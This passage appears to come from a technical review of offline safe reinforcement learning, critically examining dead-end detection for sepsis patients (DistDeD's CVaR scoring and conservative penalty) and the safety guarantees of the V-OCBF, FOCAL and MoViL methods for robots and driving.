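The researchers acknowledge that they did not use methods designed for fixed data and that the networks probably still extrapolate. They also did not examine how the results vary with patients' demographic details, test the program at another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice. They say nobody should use the flags alone to refuse treatment. The study shows that its flags are associated with later death, but not that avoiding the flagged treatments would save patients.

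### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

Killian and colleagues (2023) argue that the 2021 method is too optimistic because it relies on a single expected value. Their version, DistDeD, learns the whole distribution of returns for each treatment and scores the treatment by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes (the worst tenth when $\alpha = 0.1$). This average is never above the overall average, so a cap of $1 + \text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is at least as strict as the usual one and still satisfies the security condition.

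That argument is correct for exact distributions, but the failure reward makes them very simple. Every episode returns either −1 or 0, so the probability of failure $p$ determines the whole distribution, and

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min(1,\; p/\alpha).$$

For example, with $p = 0.04$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, failures make up 40% of the worst tenth of outcomes, so CVaR is −0.4. With exact values, CVaR therefore adds no information about danger beyond the mean. It only rescales the failure probability and treats any probability at or above $\alpha$ as certain failure. At L with $\alpha = 0.5$, walking has a CVaR of −0.2, while running and jumping both have −1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, all three have −1, so CVaR no longer distinguishes walking, the best action, from certain death.

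A threshold of −0.5 on CVaR flags any risk of at least $\alpha/2$. A hospital that wanted more cautious warnings could get the same effect by moving the threshold on $Q_D$.

The worst outcomes in this distribution come from bad luck, not from missing data. If the network wrongly estimates that an untried treatment always succeeds, its CVaR is 0 for every $\alpha$. DistDeD therefore also needs a way to be pessimistic about unseen treatments. It borrows a penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for fixed data. In its usual form, the penalty added to the training loss is

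$$\beta\,\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\Big].$$

The first term lowers the values of all treatments, especially the highest values, and the second raises the value of the recorded treatment. An untried treatment therefore looks worse than it otherwise would. But the penalty does not guarantee that every value is too low. In a dead-end, every treatment ends in death, including the recorded one, and the second term can make the recorded treatment look slightly safer than it is.

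The strength $\beta$ needs tuning. Killian and colleagues used 0.035 for the sepsis data. When $\beta$ was above 0.2, DistDeD did worse than the 2021 method for every $\alpha$.

### Where the reported gains come from

Killian and colleagues evaluated DistDeD using data from 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died. They divided each stay into hourly steps. The test set contained 1,070 survivors and 167 patients who died. They also trained the 2021 method on the same data for comparison, and report that DistDeD's warnings came 10 hours earlier on average and that it increased detection by 20%.

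The 20% is a relative increase in the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a score indicating greater danger than a randomly chosen survivor does. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the program estimates | AUC without the penalty | AUC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return only (2021 method) | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distribution of returns | 0.774 | 0.791 |

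Adding the penalty to the 2021 method gives about four fifths of the total improvement. Also learning the distribution raises the AUC by only another 0.022, about the standard error of a single AUC with so few deaths. Learning the distribution helps much more without the penalty, but the formula for CVaR suggests that this gain comes from better estimates rather than from focusing on the worst outcomes.

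The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran 100 trials to choose DistDeD's settings but kept the 2021 method's network size and learning rate from the original study. DistDeD's AUC was 0.702 with 75% of the training data, barely different from its score with 25%, but rose to 0.791 with all the data. More data alone does not easily explain such a jump, so tuning on the full dataset may have contributed.

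The earlier warnings depend heavily on the thresholds. The 2021 method used its yellow thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, while DistDeD used −0.5 and 0.5 with CVaR. The next table shows how many patients got a flag at any point during their stay.

| Method | Patients who died with a flag | Survivors with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 41% | 11% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% |
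| DistDeD, α = 0.25 | 86% | 51% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, only about one in six flagged patients died. Any method gives earlier warnings if it is set to flag more people, and DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier by a similar amount. Killian and colleagues do not compare warning times at equal false-positive rates, so we can't tell how much of the 10-hour improvement comes from better prediction.

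The fairest comparison in the table is at $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR is the mean. At that setting, DistDeD flagged 97 of the 167 patients who died and 175 survivors, while the 2021 method flagged 68 and 118. A little over a third of the patients flagged by each method died, so DistDeD flagged 29 more of the patients who died with about the same reliability. This is a real improvement on these data, but it does not come from risk aversion, because the mean gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes.

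It also suggests that the values are not well calibrated. With $\alpha = 1$, a flag means that the typical treatment has an estimated death risk of at least 50%, but only 36% of the flagged patients died. Doctors may have chosen better treatments than the typical one, but the extra deaths in the training batches, which DistDeD also uses, would also push the estimated risk above the observed death rate.

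The new data come from the same Boston hospital as the 2021 study's data and cover 2008 to 2019, which overlaps with the earlier period, so they do not provide the outside validation that study lacked. Each record stops at most 48 hours after the presumed onset of sepsis. A patient who was still in intensive care at that point and died three days later counts as a survivor, so the program treats an interrupted episode as a success. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

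### Recent methods that learn from recorded actions

More recent work on robots and driving changes the update so that it does not use values for unseen actions. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a safety function with expectile regression because fixed data are informative only about actions the recorded policy chose. This regression estimates the best value among recorded actions without a separate model of how often each action occurs.

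For the failure function, expectile regression would choose $V_D(s)$ to minimise the average over recorded actions of

$$|\omega - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_D(s,a) - V_D(s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\omega = 0.5$, the result is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\omega$ approaches 1, errors below the better actions cost more, and the result approaches the highest recorded value.

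Suppose the records at L contain equal numbers of walks, with a value of −0.1, and jumps, with a value of −1. The estimate is −0.55 for $\omega = 0.5$, −0.19 for 0.9 and −0.109 for 0.99. If only one record in a hundred is a walk, $\omega = 0.9$ gives about −0.93. A safe action that is rare in the data therefore barely raises the estimate, which is then too pessimistic but does not endanger security.

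In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of regression in their FOCAL method. They call a state infeasible if every policy eventually violates a safety constraint, which is close to the definition of a dead-end. They point out that searching for the lowest hazard over all actions uses values for unseen actions and underestimates the danger. To be more cautious, FOCAL trains two hazard estimates and uses the higher one.

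However, its label can differ from its definition when outcomes are random. FOCAL gives a safe state a hazard of −1 and a violation a hazard of 25. From its update rule, the exact hazard of a state works out as

$$26\,x - 1,$$

where $x$ is the discounted chance of a violation. The program classes a state as infeasible when this is positive, so whenever $x$ exceeds $1/26$, or about 4%. With a discount of 0.99, L would be infeasible although a robot that walks succeeds 90% of the time. A state where failure is certain but more than 324 steps away would count as feasible.

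Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on all the benchmark tasks they tested. They also prove results about how errors in the estimates affect policy training, and they bound the estimated hazard of the actions the policy learns to produce. This bound does not limit the true danger if the hazard estimate is wrong.

Wang and Zhang (2026) give a conditional guarantee in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MoViL, learns a sequence of sets of states. The first contains every state that is safe now, and each later set keeps the states from which some action is certain to lead to a state in the previous set. If computed exactly, the set after $k$ rounds contains the states from which an agent can stay safe for $k$ steps. This version of the finite horizon avoids discounting.

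MoViL uses fixed data to estimate the probability that, from each state, the recorded policy stayed safe and moved to a state in the previous set. It keeps a state if this probability is at least $p_{\min}$, which was 0.1 in the experiments. It also keeps any recorded state followed by a long enough run of safe steps.

The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and a limit on the estimation error. For example, if no probability estimate is wrong by more than 0.05 and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, every state in the final set is safe. The set also includes every group of states in which the recorded policy chose, at least 15% of the time, a safe action that kept the system within the group.

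In a finite deterministic environment, every state that has not already failed either is a dead-end or can be kept safe forever with the right actions, so the theorem restores a guarantee about dead-ends. But the error limit has to hold at every state in the previous set, including states missing from the data, where the designer cannot check it.

The guarantee fails when transitions are random. Suppose the only action in some state leads to safety 20% of the time and otherwise to failure. MoViL keeps this state in its safe set because the observed success rate is above 0.1. An action that always leads to this state would then be accepted, since MoViL only requires that the estimated chance of reaching the safe set be at least 0.99.

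Wang and Zhang tested the learned sets on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. MoViL classed 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as unsafe. FISOR, an earlier method that uses discounting, classed no unsafe states as safe, but it classed 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe. MoViL was therefore more accurate overall, though FISOR avoided the more dangerous error. The records came from 200,000 steps with random steering, so the test doesn't show how either method performs when coverage is poor.

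MoViL kept its average cost within the limit on all 17 robot and driving tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. The limit allows some violations, so this result is weaker than the theorem's guarantee of permanent safety.

All three methods can still involve unseen actions when the agent acts. FOCAL generates new actions and filters them with its learned estimates. MoViL checks an action proposed by a policy that imitates good recorded runs. If that action fails, MoViL takes the one with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, whether or not it passes the safety check. According to Wang and Zhang, *V-OCBF* filters actions using a learned model of the environment, which may be wrong for actions outside the data.

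To keep the guarantee for recorded actions, a program would also have to check each action as it runs and reject any without enough similar records. In a hospital, it could show the number of similar cases next to each estimate and give no estimate when there are too few. A doctor could then see whether a treatment looks safe because many patients survived it or because nobody in that condition received it.
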